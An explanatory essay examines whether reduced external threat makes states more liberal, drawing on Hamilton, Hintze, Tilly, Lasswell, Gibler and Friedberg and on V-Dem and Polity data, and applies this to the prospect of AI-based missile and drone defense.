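# Does security from external threat make societies more liberal, and would AI defense do so?

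## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Political scientists have argued for more than a century about whether danger from abroad affects how free a country is. A common view holds that danger gives the government more power, especially the executive, because someone has to raise an army and command it quickly. If that is right, a country that became safe could do without some of that power. AI defense, meaning the use of AI to detect, block or weaken attacks, chiefly by missile, drone or computer intrusion, has made the question practical again. If such systems worked well enough, many states might have much less to fear from their neighbors.

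Two arguments start from that possibility and reach opposite conclusions. In the hopeful one, AI makes attacks fail, so the danger falls. Governments then have less need and less excuse for emergency powers, secrecy and large forces under a single command. Legislatures, courts and opposition parties regain power, and citizens end up freer.

The pessimistic chain also starts from the premise that AI would make the country safe. Until now, a government under threat has had to get soldiers, taxes and some degree of consent from its own people, who could ask for things in return. The worry is that a government defended by machines and a small technical staff would need much less from them, so its rulers would no longer have to bargain and liberty would shrink.

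AI defense might weaken the case for concentrated power and also weaken the public's ability to resist it. The outcome would then depend on which effect is larger.

### The terms

*External threat* is the danger of attack or coercion by another state. It can be actual, as when a neighbor masses troops or opens fire. It can be perceived, meaning that leaders or citizens believe they are in danger. It can also be latent, meaning unresolved but inactive, like a claim to a border province that nobody has pressed for thirty years. Actual and perceived threat often differ, since people can be calm just before an invasion or terrified of a neighbor that has no plans to attack. Terrorism by groups without state backing falls outside this definition, though much research on frightened publics concerns terrorism, and its findings may not apply to fear of another state.

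*Centralization* is the shift of power toward the executive and away from legislatures, courts, regions and opposition parties. *Liberal democracy* means contested elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. Here, "more liberal" means stronger civil liberties and stronger limits on the executive. A wartime government that gave more people the vote but censored newspapers would make its country more democratic in one respect and less liberal.

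*Defensive dominance* is a condition in which stopping an attack costs less than mounting it. Suppose a drone costs $20,000. If the defender can shoot it down for $10,000, the defender spends less than the attacker in every exchange. If each shot costs $1 million, the attacker can win by bankrupting the defender, even if every shot hits. Some theorists expect worlds that favor defense to be freer, but the definition concerns only costs, so an enemy facing dominant defenses may be as hostile as before.

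### Strong states and illiberal states

The word "strong" causes confusion in this debate because it covers two kinds of power, which the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguished in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory, for example by taxing incomes at source or keeping records on everybody. A Chinese emperor had enormous despotic power but little infrastructural power, so subjects far from court were fairly hard for him to reach. Mann called modern capitalist democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both kinds of power, yet Mann thought neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as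 fully as Britain did.

Evidence that danger leads states to build armies, tax offices and registries is evidence about infrastructural power. It shows centralization only if the executive has also gained power relative to the legislature, the courts or its other rivals. But Mann also held that the more a state can do, the more likely it is to act despotically toward individuals and marginal groups.

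Finland is a good example of a state that is strong and liberal, and it became both next to a dangerous neighbor. It has 5.6 million people and about 1,340 kilometers of border with Russia. The Soviet Union attacked it in 1939 and took about a tenth of its territory, including most of Finnish Karelia. *Finland* (Péria-Peigné, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes the doctrine of total defense that the Finns developed during the Cold War, which enlists the population, the economy and civilian institutions in surviving an invasion. According to *What NATO Can Learn from Finland’s Defense Strategy* (2025), all men must serve for 165, 255 or 347 days after turning 18, and the country can mobilize about 280,000 troops, or one Finn in twenty. Finland nonetheless ranks eighth of 179 countries on the best-known index of liberal democracy.

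A single case like Finland can show that heavy preparation for war is compatible with liberal government, but it can't show that the threat did no harm, since nobody knows what Finland would be like with a friendlier neighbor. Péria-Peigné also warns that the Finnish model may be hard to imitate because it is so tied to the country's history. And Finland defends itself with its citizens, so a state that got the same safety from automated interceptors would be a different case.

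### Measuring liberty

To compare countries, researchers need a score for each country in each year. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, based at the University of Gothenburg, produces such scores from expert ratings. It asks experts, typically five or more per indicator, to rate features of a country's politics, such as media censorship or violence around elections. It then combines the ratings into indices from 0 to 1, with a range of uncertainty around each score.

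The index that matters most here is the Liberal Democracy Index, which has an electoral part and a liberal part. As Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, define them, the electoral part covers free and recurring elections, universal suffrage, and freedom for parties, speech and the press. The liberal part covers checks on the executive by the legislature and the judiciary, the rule of law and equal civil liberties. The split does not quite match the everyday meaning of "liberal", since free speech sits on the electoral side. Here are some of their scores for 2025:

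| Country | Electoral index | Liberal component | Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Finland | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| South Korea | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Taiwan | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Ukraine | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Uruguay | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Eswatini | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Each of the first five countries faces a state that has invaded it or claims it, and their overall scores run from 0.84 down to 0.24. Uruguay and Eswatini, a monarchy in southern Africa, have no such enemy, and they score 0.79 and 0.10. The countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them by eye can neither confirm nor refute the idea that threat centralizes power. Singapore is in the table because its courts and legal order score far better than its elections, so a study that used only the electoral index would miss much of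 what "liberal" means.

The scores also have limits. The uncertainty on Finland's is about 0.05 either way, too wide to distinguish it from Estonia's. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators point out in a commentary printed with the report that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. Changes in the scores one year after a threat rises or falls are therefore mostly noise. Experts also rate the conduct of elections only in election years, which is partly why nearly all of the United States' fall from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025 came from constraints on the executive, the rule of law, civil liberties and the media.

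The older alternative is the Polity Project's score, which rates every independent state with at least 500,000 people from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy, for the years 1800 to 2018. It combines six measures of how executives come to office, what constrains them, and how open political competition is. Polity is useful for studying centralization because it covers a long period and measures constraints on the executive. It measures liberty poorly because it has no component for civil liberties. A wartime government that interned a minority and opened people's mail could keep its score if it kept its elections and parliament. Polity also codes only the institutions of central government, so a transfer of power from the regions to the capital may barely change the score.

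### Measuring threat

Threat is harder to measure. Researchers most often use data on militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force short of war against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists such disputes from 1816 to 2014. Coding them takes judgment. In one round of corrections, the project's researchers re-examined nearly 150 disputes that other scholars had questioned and changed 74 of them.

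Records of disputes measure actual threat, but they miss threats that deterrence keeps from becoming disputes. A country that lives in fear behind a well-armed frontier can look as safe in the data as one with no enemies. To measure latent threat, researchers use border claims, in which one government demands land that another holds, and rivalries, in which two states have treated each other as enemies for many years. For perceived threat they use surveys, which measure belief directly but go back only a few decades and cover far fewer countries. Two studies can reach different conclusions about threat and liberty without either being wrong, if one counted disputes and the other counted border claims.

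The choice of how to measure external threat will matter a lot for AI defense. A country whose interceptors destroyed every incoming drone might be safer than ever and still have more disputes than before, since an enemy could keep probing. Its border claims and rivalries might not change at all.

Conquest complicates the question further. The largest one-year fall ever recorded on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, 0.49, happened in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. An external threat destroyed Dutch democracy, but no Dutch executive had gathered power to meet it. A study that groups such years with cases of centralization at home will overstate how much external threats lead governments to centralize power.

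### Why a correlation would not settle it

If a study of many countries over many decades found that the safer ones were more liberal, that would be consistent with safety making societies more liberal, but also with several other explanations.

Democracy may itself produce peace. In *Democracy as a Security Asset*, written for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democracy abroad, Merkel (2026) reviewed some three decades of research and concluded that peace and democracy influence each other. Opposition parties can publicly dispute a leader's claims about an enemy, legislatures may have to approve the use of force, and leaders who lose a war can expect voters to punish them. Democracies also rarely fight one another. Argentina is a small example of liberalization coming before a fall in threat. Its military rulers came close to war with Chile in 1978 over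 islands at the Beagle Channel. Elected government returned in 1983, and the next year the new government signed a treaty after voters approved a settlement. The Vatican had been mediating for years, so the return to elected government doesn't fully explain the result. The political scientist Douglas Gibler's theory of territorial peace offers another account, in which settled borders come first and both peace and democracy follow.

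Wealth may produce both security and liberty. Rich countries that trade heavily have a lot to lose from war, and many scholars think prosperity also gives people the education and property to demand rights. Luxembourg is among the richest countries per head, no neighbor threatens it, and it scores 0.78 on the Liberal Democracy Index. Its security might explain its liberty, or its wealth might explain both, and we can't tell which from Luxembourg alone.

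Rulers can also exaggerate or create external threats. On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court reduced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol's prison sentence for ordering drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the flights were meant to provoke Pyongyang and create a pretext for the martial law that Yoon declared in December 2024. By the court's account, the plan to take power caused the danger. But anyone who compared tension with North Korea to the president's power that autumn would see both rise, tension first, and would probably conclude that the danger had caused the power grab. The pretext was useful because North Korea was a real enemy.

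Merkel distinguishes militarisation from securitisation. Militarisation is the growth of armies, defense budgets and the role of soldiers in government. Securitisation is the framing of an issue as a matter of survival, so that exceptional measures look legitimate. Finland has militarised heavily without losing its liberal institutions. Yoon tried securitisation, and a legislature that still worked stopped it.

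Merkel ranks research designs by how well they handle these problems. Simple comparisons of countries at one time rank lowest, and Merkel does not accept them as causal evidence on their own. Panel studies with fixed effects rank higher. They compare each country with itself over many years, which removes the influence of things that stay constant, such as mountains or a long coastline, but not of things that change alongside the threat, such as income. Natural experiments rank higher still. In these, the danger changed for reasons unrelated to the country's own politics, for instance because a hostile neighbor collapsed from within. True experiments rank highest, but researchers cannot assign invasions at random. They can, however, show some people an alarming news story and others a dull one, then ask both groups about civil liberties.

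Merkel grades the evidence that insecurity makes citizens favor strong leaders and tolerate limits on liberty as strong, but the evidence that it expands executive authority as only moderate. The question here is mainly about institutions, where the evidence is weaker. A convincing answer would need to show that limits on executives shifted in the years after a country's danger changed for outside reasons, and did not shift in similar countries whose danger stayed the same. The result would also have to hold when threat is measured by border claims instead of disputes, or institutions by V-Dem instead of Polity.

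Direct evidence on AI defense is also missing, because no country has yet lived behind automated defenses for a generation. Past periods of safety came from friendlier neighbors, distance, allies or the fall of an enemy, and they provide some evidence on whether less danger reduces executive power. To judge whether rulers would stop answering to the public, we need different evidence, on how governments behaved when they could secure themselves without asking their citizens for service or taxes.

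## Why would danger from outside concentrate power at home?

Alexander Hamilton gave one of the clearest early statements of the idea in *The Federalist 8*, which he wrote under the pen name Publius in November 1787 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. He asked what would happen if the American states refused to unite and became separate countries.

He thought they would fight, as neighboring countries usually do. At first the wars would be raids, since the states had no fortified frontiers and would put off raising regular armies. Then the weaker states would create permanent professional armies to make up for their smaller populations. They would also have to strengthen the executive, because war tends to "increase the executive at the expence of the legislative authority". Larger states would lose battles to these smaller ones and copy them. Soon every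 state would have a government something like those of the European monarchies, though none had wanted one. The public would go along, since years of alarm make even people who love liberty "willing to run the risk of being less free".

Hamilton also argued that where war is always close, soldiers matter more and ordinary citizens less. Armies violate the rights of people in border districts so often that those people stop expecting to have any. They start to see soldiers as protectors, then as superiors, and can then easily come to accept them as masters. In a country that enemies seldom reach, rulers have no good pretext for a large army, and a small one can't overpower the whole public. His example was Britain, which he thought the sea and a strong navy had helped keep free. On the continent, he thought, it would probably have ended up under an absolute monarch.

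Hamilton thought that defense had the advantage in the Europe of his day. Chains of fortresses and disciplined troops let a small force stop a much larger one, so campaigns ended with a few towns changing hands. Yet he considered most of the continent unfree, because this defense depended on large armies that rulers kept permanently at home. If he was right, strong defense, including defense by AI, doesn't by itself make a country freer. It also matters what the government has to keep at home to provide that defense.

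He also considered the objection that the republics of ancient Greece fought constantly but did not end up with standing armies. He answered that their citizens were the soldiers. Modern people were busy with farming and trade, and modern finance let governments pay for armies "distinct from the body of the citizens". On this view, danger threatens liberty most when soldiers are a separate group from the citizens.

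Hamilton was an advocate, and his evidence was mainly one comparison, between Britain and its neighbors. Britain differed from France in more than geography.

### Armies, navies and taxes

The German historian Otto Hintze built a history of European government around much the same comparison in a 1906 lecture in Dresden, published in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006). He thought that class conflict alone was a one-sided explanation of history and that pressure from other states had done more to shape the internal structure of governments.

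France and the Habsburgs were rivals for almost two centuries, and rulers on the continent came to need standing armies. To pay for and command them, rulers broke the power of those who could refuse. Richelieu, France's chief minister, crushed the independence of the provinces so that the crown could fight Spain and Austria. The ruler of Brandenburg won a struggle with his assemblies over the upkeep of a standing army. In Prussia, the kingdom that grew out of Brandenburg, every minister of state also bore the title of minister of war, and retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled the lower ranks of the civil service.

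The sea protected England, so it needed a navy more than an army, and it kept its Parliament. Hintze added to Hamilton's argument by explaining why the type of force matters. A king could use an army against his own subjects, and its organization spread into the rest of the state, whereas a navy is of little use against enemies at home. Parliament also kept a check on England's small standing army, which became illegal unless Parliament renewed its approval every year. By this reasoning, an interceptor that can only hit incoming missiles is more like a navy, and a fleet of armed drones that can patrol a city is more like an army.

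Hintze did not think safety always favors liberty. While Rome was fighting its neighbors, it kept extending citizenship because it needed more soldiers. Then it conquered nearly everyone who could threaten it. The republic fell to generals whose troops had become loyal to them on long campaigns in distant provinces. Citizens had little say in government under the emperors, even though other states posed little threat. The people of Italy, who already paid no direct taxes, no longer had to serve in the army either. Paid soldiers from the provinces replaced them and increasingly decided who would be emperor.

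Hintze also thought that people who take on public duties, such as military service, tend to gain public rights in the long run. Prussia freed its serfs, then introduced universal military service, and eventually adopted a constitution with an elected parliament. But equal suffrage did not follow automatically, and the army still owed its loyalty to the king. When parliament challenged the king's control of the army and its budget in the 1860s, the king won.

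Hamilton and Hintze wrote mostly about soldiers, while the American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote more about the money that paid for them. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) describes a cycle that ran through several centuries of European history. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals needed men, food and weapons, and he took them from the people under his control. To do that regularly, he needed tax collectors, courts and police. While building these, he also disarmed, killed or bought off the local nobles who stood in his way, which let him collect more and fight larger wars. Tilly thought nobody in this process had set out to create a modern state.

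Taxes and debts that rose in wartime rarely fell all the way back. The French crown's debt grew from about 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, when it equaled eighteen years of royal revenue. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. If this pattern holds more generally, a government will keep some of the power it gains from danger after the danger has passed.

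Tilly compared governments to protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people to reduce it, and he thought governments often fit this definition because they provoke or invent the foreign dangers they offer protection from. The drone flights over North Korea that a court held against Yoon Suk Yeol would be an example.

But Tilly's account also gives a reason to expect the opposite of what Hamilton feared. When ordinary people resisted rulers' demands for taxes and recruits hard enough, the rulers made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. He thought many newer states had missed this stage. The United States and the Soviet Union armed their client governments and guaranteed their borders, so the clients' armies grew strong without any such bargain with the public, and generals had a strong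 incentive to seize power. So two governments facing the same danger could treat their people very differently, depending on whether they got the means to meet it from their own people or from a foreign power.

By the time of the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was taxing its people almost three times as heavily as France was, and it had the stronger parliament. Tilly explained that Britain could do this with relatively few officials because it relied on customs and excise duties, which were cheap to collect. His essay mostly explains how war increased what Mann called infrastructural power. He acknowledged that it offered "no evidence worthy of the name", only illustrations of an argument.

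A London Review of Books review of *Birth of the Leviathan*, a history of early European states, points to Poland and Hungary, which most theorists have ignored, as exceptions to the pattern. Poland suffered repeated defeats, and by the end of the eighteenth century its neighbors had divided up all of it. Ottoman armies crushed Hungary and occupied part of it for a century and a half. Hungary survived under Habsburg military protection but successfully resisted Habsburg attempts to reorganize its administration. So danger sometimes destroyed states without centralizing them first. A study of only the surviving states would overstate the link between war and strong government, because it would leave out many that failed to adapt.

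### The garrison state

By 1941, aircraft could bomb cities far behind any front line. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell thought this would change the relation between war and government. In *The Garrison State*, he described a world in which "specialists on violence" had replaced businessmen, whom he called specialists on bargaining, as the most powerful group in society.

He called this "no dogmatic forecast" and "a picture of the probable", one of several futures to which a reasonable person would assign different probabilities. He meant it to help researchers decide what to study while there was still time. He admitted that no country had yet combined military rule with modern technology. Great powers had given soldiers enormous authority in emergencies, but the public had never accepted that authority as permanent.

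Lasswell called the new element the "socialization of danger". In older wars, soldiers took the risks while most people at home were safe. Bombing put everyone at risk, and civilian deaths might outnumber military ones. Rulers could therefore keep a whole population afraid, but they also needed its cooperation, since an unhappy worker could easily sabotage an assembly line. Lasswell expected them to rely heavily on propaganda and to narrow income differences so that people would feel they were sharing the burden. The officers in charge would have to learn management and public relations, and would come to look rather like civilian executives. Everyone would have a duty to work, and those who refused would face the choice "to obey or die".

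Lasswell expected power to be far less equal than income. Plebiscites would replace elections, because an election lets people form and express opinions while a plebiscite only invites them to agree as a group. The government would ban rival parties, or all parties, and control what people could say in public. Any legislature that survived would meet briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and ratify the leadership's decisions. Independent churches, unions and clubs would disappear or become part of the government. Officials would still talk about democracy, but it would be what Lasswell called "mystic" democracy, in which leaders speak in the name of the people, rather than "instrumental" democracy, in which many people share power.

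Permanent danger would also serve the rulers' interests. They would use war scares to persuade people to accept fewer consumer goods, and because scares lose their effect, they would sometimes want a real war. But Lasswell also thought senior officers with high incomes might prefer parades to fighting, because a real war could force them to make economic concessions to everyone else.

One remark in Lasswell's article has become more relevant since he wrote it. Machines were reducing the demand for unskilled labor, and he wrote that "as the value of labor declines in production, it also declines in warfare", so rulers would treat it "with less consideration". He thought a state had to show unskilled workers respect while it relied on them as fighters. Once it stopped relying on them, they would be the people most likely to end up in compulsory labor gangs, along with political suspects.

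In Lasswell's account, fear keeps rulers in control, but their need for fighters makes them treat workers with some respect. His account is therefore consistent with both the hopeful and the pessimistic view of AI defense.

A weakness of the article's theory is that it leaves out how much danger is enough to concentrate power and what might stop the process. Finland's case shows that danger alone is not enough.

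### Why land matters

The political scientist Douglas Gibler narrowed the claim to threats against a state's own territory. In *The Territorial Peace* (2012), he proposed three ways such threats shift power toward the executive. The three work on different groups of people, and he expected them to reinforce one another.

Most foreign policy disputes don't affect citizens' daily lives, but the prospect of a neighbor's army occupying their land does. Fear of occupation pushes aside other concerns, such as prices or schools, and people look to their leader for protection, so they are receptive when the leader asks for more power. Gibler's example is Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have fought over since 1947. He argues that the land itself offers few resources and no overwhelming strategic advantage, but that people in both countries care about it intensely because an attack there is an attack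 on the homeland by the state next door.

A state needs a large standing army to hold land against a neighbor, and the army remains in peacetime, when the government can use it for repression. Hintze made a similar point about armies and navies, but Gibler applies the argument to borders anywhere in the world. An island state with a hostile neighbor across the water would need fewer troops than a state with the same neighbor across a river.

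Opposition parties usually gain by criticizing the leader. When the homeland is in danger, criticism looks disloyal, so they support the leader's efforts to secure the country. The leader can use this temporary drop in resistance to gain lasting powers, for example by weakening the legislature or the courts. The opposition then has fewer ways to constrain the leader when it is willing to criticize again.

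The step from temporary support to permanent powers seems the weakest part of this account. Parties may rally behind a leader for a few months after an attack, but they have an interest in not giving away powers that they hope to check or one day hold. To make the powers permanent, a leader probably needs either a long period of danger or an opposition that was already weak. South Korea has faced a threat on its border for more than seventy years, yet its legislature voted to lift martial law in December 2024.

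Gibler argues that states centralize in anticipation of conflict, sometimes during long periods of danger, so studies that look only at the effects of actual wars will miss much of the centralization. A neighbor's territorial claim, a growing army across the border or a history of fighting over land can be enough to cause it. He also expects centralization to affect foreign policy in turn. Leaders who have gained power from a territorial dispute must then pursue it because the public now fears the neighbor, so the dispute keeps coming back.

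He says this is a theory of centralization, not of how countries become democratic. He also accepts that there are exceptions. India, for example, has remained democratic despite the dispute that he uses to explain why Pakistan's army became so powerful. Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds statistically across many countries.

Gibler's account gives a more precise reason than Lasswell's to doubt that good defenses would be enough. A shield that made occupation impossible might ease citizens' fear of it. But if the neighbor kept claiming the land and probing the shield, leaders could still present the homeland as under threat. A large land army would become less necessary only if the shield worked against ground forces as well as missiles.

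### Why the United States did not become a garrison state

The Cold War United States is the best test of Lasswell's picture. He had named it as a country where a garrison state might appear. For more than forty years after 1945, it faced a powerful enemy whose bombers, and later missiles, could reach its cities. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) describes how American leaders had long used the risk of a garrison state to argue for involvement abroad. Woodrow Wilson warned in 1919 that if the country stayed out of the League of Nations, it would need "a great standing army" and could not remain free. The Truman administration warned in its 1950 strategy paper, NSC-68, that if Soviet power kept growing, many Americans would want a "regimented system" at home. These leaders hoped to keep the danger far enough away that the country would not have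 to reorganize itself around it.

The United States did reorganize to some extent, but less than many people expected. To explain why, the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg studied how the government turned the country's resources into military power between 1945 and about 1961 (*In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, 2000). He examined taxes, conscription, arms production, military research and support for industries that the military relied on. In each case, he found that the alternatives with serious support at the time would have placed heavier burdens on society and given Washington more power.

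- **Taxes.** They were higher than most Americans wanted. But many Republicans in Congress wanted lower taxes and a smaller defense budget, and President Eisenhower was determined to balance the budget, so there was a limit to what the military could spend.
- **Conscription.** President Truman wanted Universal Military Training, which would have put every fit young man through a period of military training. Congress never passed it. The government kept a draft that took only some of them.
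- **Arms production.** The government bought most of its weapons from private companies, where it might have made them in its own factories or planned the industry centrally. A program to move industry away from likely targets had faded by the late 1950s. Petersen (2003), in *Lecture 2*, of a course on civil-military relations at MIT, summarized Friedberg's earlier work on the subject by calling the result a "contract state".

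Friedberg attributes these outcomes to institutions and ideas. The Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, so opponents had many chances to block a proposal. Americans had also long distrusted central government, and calling a proposal statist, fairly or not, could damage it. Many top officials shared this distrust, which is unusual because national leaders generally want a stronger state. Friedberg also notes that some southern Democrats who defended states' rights were also defending racial segregation, and that some Republicans who wanted a smaller army would have left America's allies on their own.

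A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons made a garrison state unnecessary. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that they let a country with a weak central government have the most formidable military in the world. If a few thousand bombs can deter an invasion, a state can do without millions of soldiers. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not make any particular policy inevitable. Several plausible American strategies would have combined them with mass training and much more government control of industry. He also points to the Soviet Union, which had the same weapons but chose a long war economy and a huge army.

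He is probably right that technology did not settle the matter. But the comparison with the Soviet Union can't separate the effect of institutions from other differences between the two countries. The Soviet Union was a one-party dictatorship long before the Cold War began, and it had suffered a German invasion that killed more than 20 million of its people. Nuclear weapons may well have helped American opponents of a strong state win, because these opponents could reject mass mobilization without seeming to leave the country undefended. If so, technology and institutions together limited the state's power.

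Geography also limits what the American case can show. The Soviet Union could destroy American cities, but it had no army on the U.S. border and claimed no American land. Petersen asked his students whether the United States would have been the same if the Soviet Union had been where Canada is. Gibler's theory suggests it would not have been. The case therefore counts against Lasswell's idea that danger from the air is enough to produce a garrison state, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a hostile neighbor.

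Other historians think Friedberg makes the outcome sound too mild. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books contrasted his book with Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron*, which argued that Americans had to live with military influence in civilian affairs, an "increasingly imperial presidency" and persistent budget deficits. Friedberg doesn't deny that the state grew, but he calls the common view that the country became a "national security state" incomplete, because it overlooks how much larger the state could have become and how many influential people thought it would have to.

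A harder objection is that parts of the state worked in secret. Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, and President Truman set up the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, by a classified memorandum in 1952. For about twenty years the CIA opened letters between Americans and people in the Soviet Union. The Federal Bureau of Investigation spied on civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War and tried to disrupt them. Most Americans learned of this only in the 1970s, largely through the press and a Senate investigation.

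These activities lie outside the main subject of Friedberg's book, so they don't refute his account of taxes, conscription and industry, but they suggest a limit to it. Higher taxes needed a vote in Congress, and universal training would have taken a year or so from the sons of nearly every family. Voters could see those burdens and object to them. Opening mail took a small staff and a modest budget, and the people whose letters were opened did not know. The American tradition of distrusting government did much less to stop it, perhaps because the government had to ask so little of the public.

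## Do settled borders come before democracy?

Political scientists can't run experiments on whether dangerous neighbors make a country less free, but they can compare many countries over many decades. Much of this work began as an attempt to explain why democracies almost never fight wars against each other. The usual explanation is that democracy makes countries peaceful toward one another, but peace may have come first, with democracy developing mainly in places where people had little to fear from neighboring countries.

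Thompson (1996), in *Democracy and peace*, argued that this second explanation was at least partly right. He thought the first wave of liberal republics and democracies emerged and survived much more easily because it was already settled which state would dominate their region. These countries mostly stayed out of contests for supremacy and new territory, so they were less likely to attack their neighbors, democratic or not. Hintze similarly argued that England kept its Parliament partly because the sea protected it. But the first wave contained too few countries to establish a general pattern.

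### Early tests

Mousseau and Shi (1999), in *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship*, tested whether countries become more autocratic in the years before a war. Two democracies are rarely on opposite sides when a war starts, so if war explained this by turning democracies into dictatorships, the change would have to happen before the fighting.

They examined wars between 1816 and 1992 that involved neighbors or major powers. They used interrupted time-series analysis, which here tracks a country's democracy score over a run of years and tests whether the trend changes as war approaches. Countries were about as likely to become more democratic before a war as to become more autocratic. The same was true of countries that were already democracies.

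Mousseau and Shi took this as evidence that causation runs only from democracy to peace, but the test was too narrow to show that. The whole period had only 71 wars between states, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. The test would also miss any centralization that happened, as Gibler expects, long before the war. A country that had built a large army and weakened its parliament thirty years earlier, in fear of a neighbor, would show no change in the last few years before the war.

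A further problem is what they counted as change. They acknowledged that governments often restrict rights during wars, as when the United States suspended the right to trial during its Civil War and interned citizens of Japanese descent during the Second World War. But they thought such measures did not necessarily amount to a broad institutional change toward autocracy. That is reasonable in a study of why democracies don't fight each other, but such measures are a large part of what a study of whether danger makes societies less liberal should count.

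Some early evidence supported the peace-first view. Mousseau and Shi cite a 1995 study by Manus Midlarsky, who treated sea borders as a sign of safety and found that countries more exposed to threat were less likely to have strong political rights. But coastlines don't change, so his result depends on comparing countries that also differ in wealth, trade and history.

### When land changes hands peacefully

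Gibler and Tir (2010), in *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, suspected that earlier researchers had found little because they treated every country that was not fighting as at peace. They separated negative peace, the absence of conflict, from positive peace, which also involves trust and cooperation. North and South Korea have had negative peace for most of the time since 1953, while Norway and Sweden have positive peace. If the fear of losing land is what strengthens the executive, a quiet but disputed border should harm liberty nearly as much as a violent one.

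These terms come from the peace researcher Johan Galtung. They dominated academic discussion for decades, according to Paul Diehl's introduction to H-Diplo's *Roundtable 17-11* (2025), and scholars have recently proposed many refinements. The simple version is difficult to use in statistical work because trust is hard to observe.

Gibler and Tir used peaceful transfers of territory as a sign of settled borders. Leaders have a lot to lose by giving up land, so a government that does it voluntarily probably accepts the new border. Tir and Gibler call such a transfer a "high-cost signal" in *Rethinking Kantian Peace*. In their 2010 study, they found that states tended to reduce their militaries and become more democratic after these transfers. They also found that the type of government did not explain which states made transfers, which suggests that the transfers were not a result of democracy.

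Agreed border transfers and later democracy may have a common cause. Two governments that can agree to move a border are already getting along better than most rivals. Whatever improved their relations, such as a new leadership that wanted trade and foreign investment, may also have led to elections later. The transfer would then be a sign of better relations without having caused the elections.

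Russia and China are clear exceptions. In 2008 Russia handed China one island and about half of another, which settled the last of a border the two countries had fought over in 1969. Both governments have since become more repressive. In 2012 Gibler wrote that Russia was becoming less of a threat to China, that China's other neighbors posed few serious challenges, and that this could be good for democracy "eventually". In 2018 China abolished its limit on presidential terms. A defender of the theory could reply that China still has a disputed border with India and claims Taiwan, and that Russia went on to fight over land in Ukraine. But a country with many neighbors nearly always has some dispute that could explain why it didn't become more liberal, so the theory is hard to test on large powers.

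Gibler argues that settling borders lets party competition and checks on the executive return, which makes democracy likely if the country also has whatever else democracy requires, perhaps wealth or a middle class. He gives Japan as an example of a country that became a strong democracy once it was satisfied with its territory. But the United States occupied Japan after 1945 and dismantled the emperor's system of control and the military's influence on politics. Because the new borders and the occupation came at the same time, the case is weak evidence of what the borders did alone.

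Gibler and Tir's *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering* uses the same idea to explain why democracies tend to cluster geographically. A settled border makes both sides safer, so both can demilitarize and liberalize. They report that data from after the Second World War support this. Most other scholars explain the clusters by imitation, or by the help that established democracies give to neighbors in transition. All of these could operate at once in a region like Western Europe.

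### The order of events

Andrew Owsiak and John Vasquez compared the dates on which neighboring states settled their borders with the dates on which both became democracies. They found that settlement usually came first, as we would expect if settled borders cause democracy.

Gibler and Owsiak (2018), in *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919 to 2001*, found little evidence that democracies are better at settling borders. Two neighbors were rarely both democracies when they signed their first border agreement or when they settled the whole border. Democracies were no better at keeping a border settled afterward. In an earlier draft, *Democracy and the Settlement of International Borders, 1919-2000*, they found that other conditions predicted settlement better, including whether international law favored one side's claim, whether the two states were allies, and how much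 the border mattered to them.

Some of this ordering would appear even if borders had no effect on democracy, because colonial powers drew many borders before the countries on either side became independent, and democracies were uncommon for most of the period. Gibler notes that pairs of democracies have only recently made up as much as 20 percent of the international system. So the dates are fairly weak evidence that settled borders lead to democracy. They are better evidence against the claim that democracy leads to settled borders, since if democracies were better at settling borders, that should have shown up in the data.

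Studying countries in pairs can hide the influence of one country's politics. Argentina's return to elected government may have helped bring about the Beagle Channel treaty, but Chile remained a dictatorship until 1990, so a test of joint democracy would record the treaty as coming before democracy.

Gibler and his co-authors also argue that settled borders explain why democracies so rarely fight each other. But Park and Colaresi (2014) reanalyzed Gibler's evidence and found that pairs of democracies were still more peaceful than other pairs of states after controlling for border stability.

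### Do threatened democracies fail more often?

Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, avoided part of the timing problem by starting with countries that were already democracies and asking which ones stopped being democratic. Their sample was every democracy with a contiguous neighbor between 1946 and 2016. They estimated the latent threat to each one's territory on a continuous scale and allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate. Democracies under high threat failed at higher rates, even after the researchers accounted for other common causes of democratic failure.

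This may be the most relevant of the studies by Gibler and his colleagues, because most people worried about AI defense have established democracies in mind. A selection effect might even make the result an underestimate. If danger stops many countries from becoming democracies, those that became democracies despite it were probably sturdier than average.

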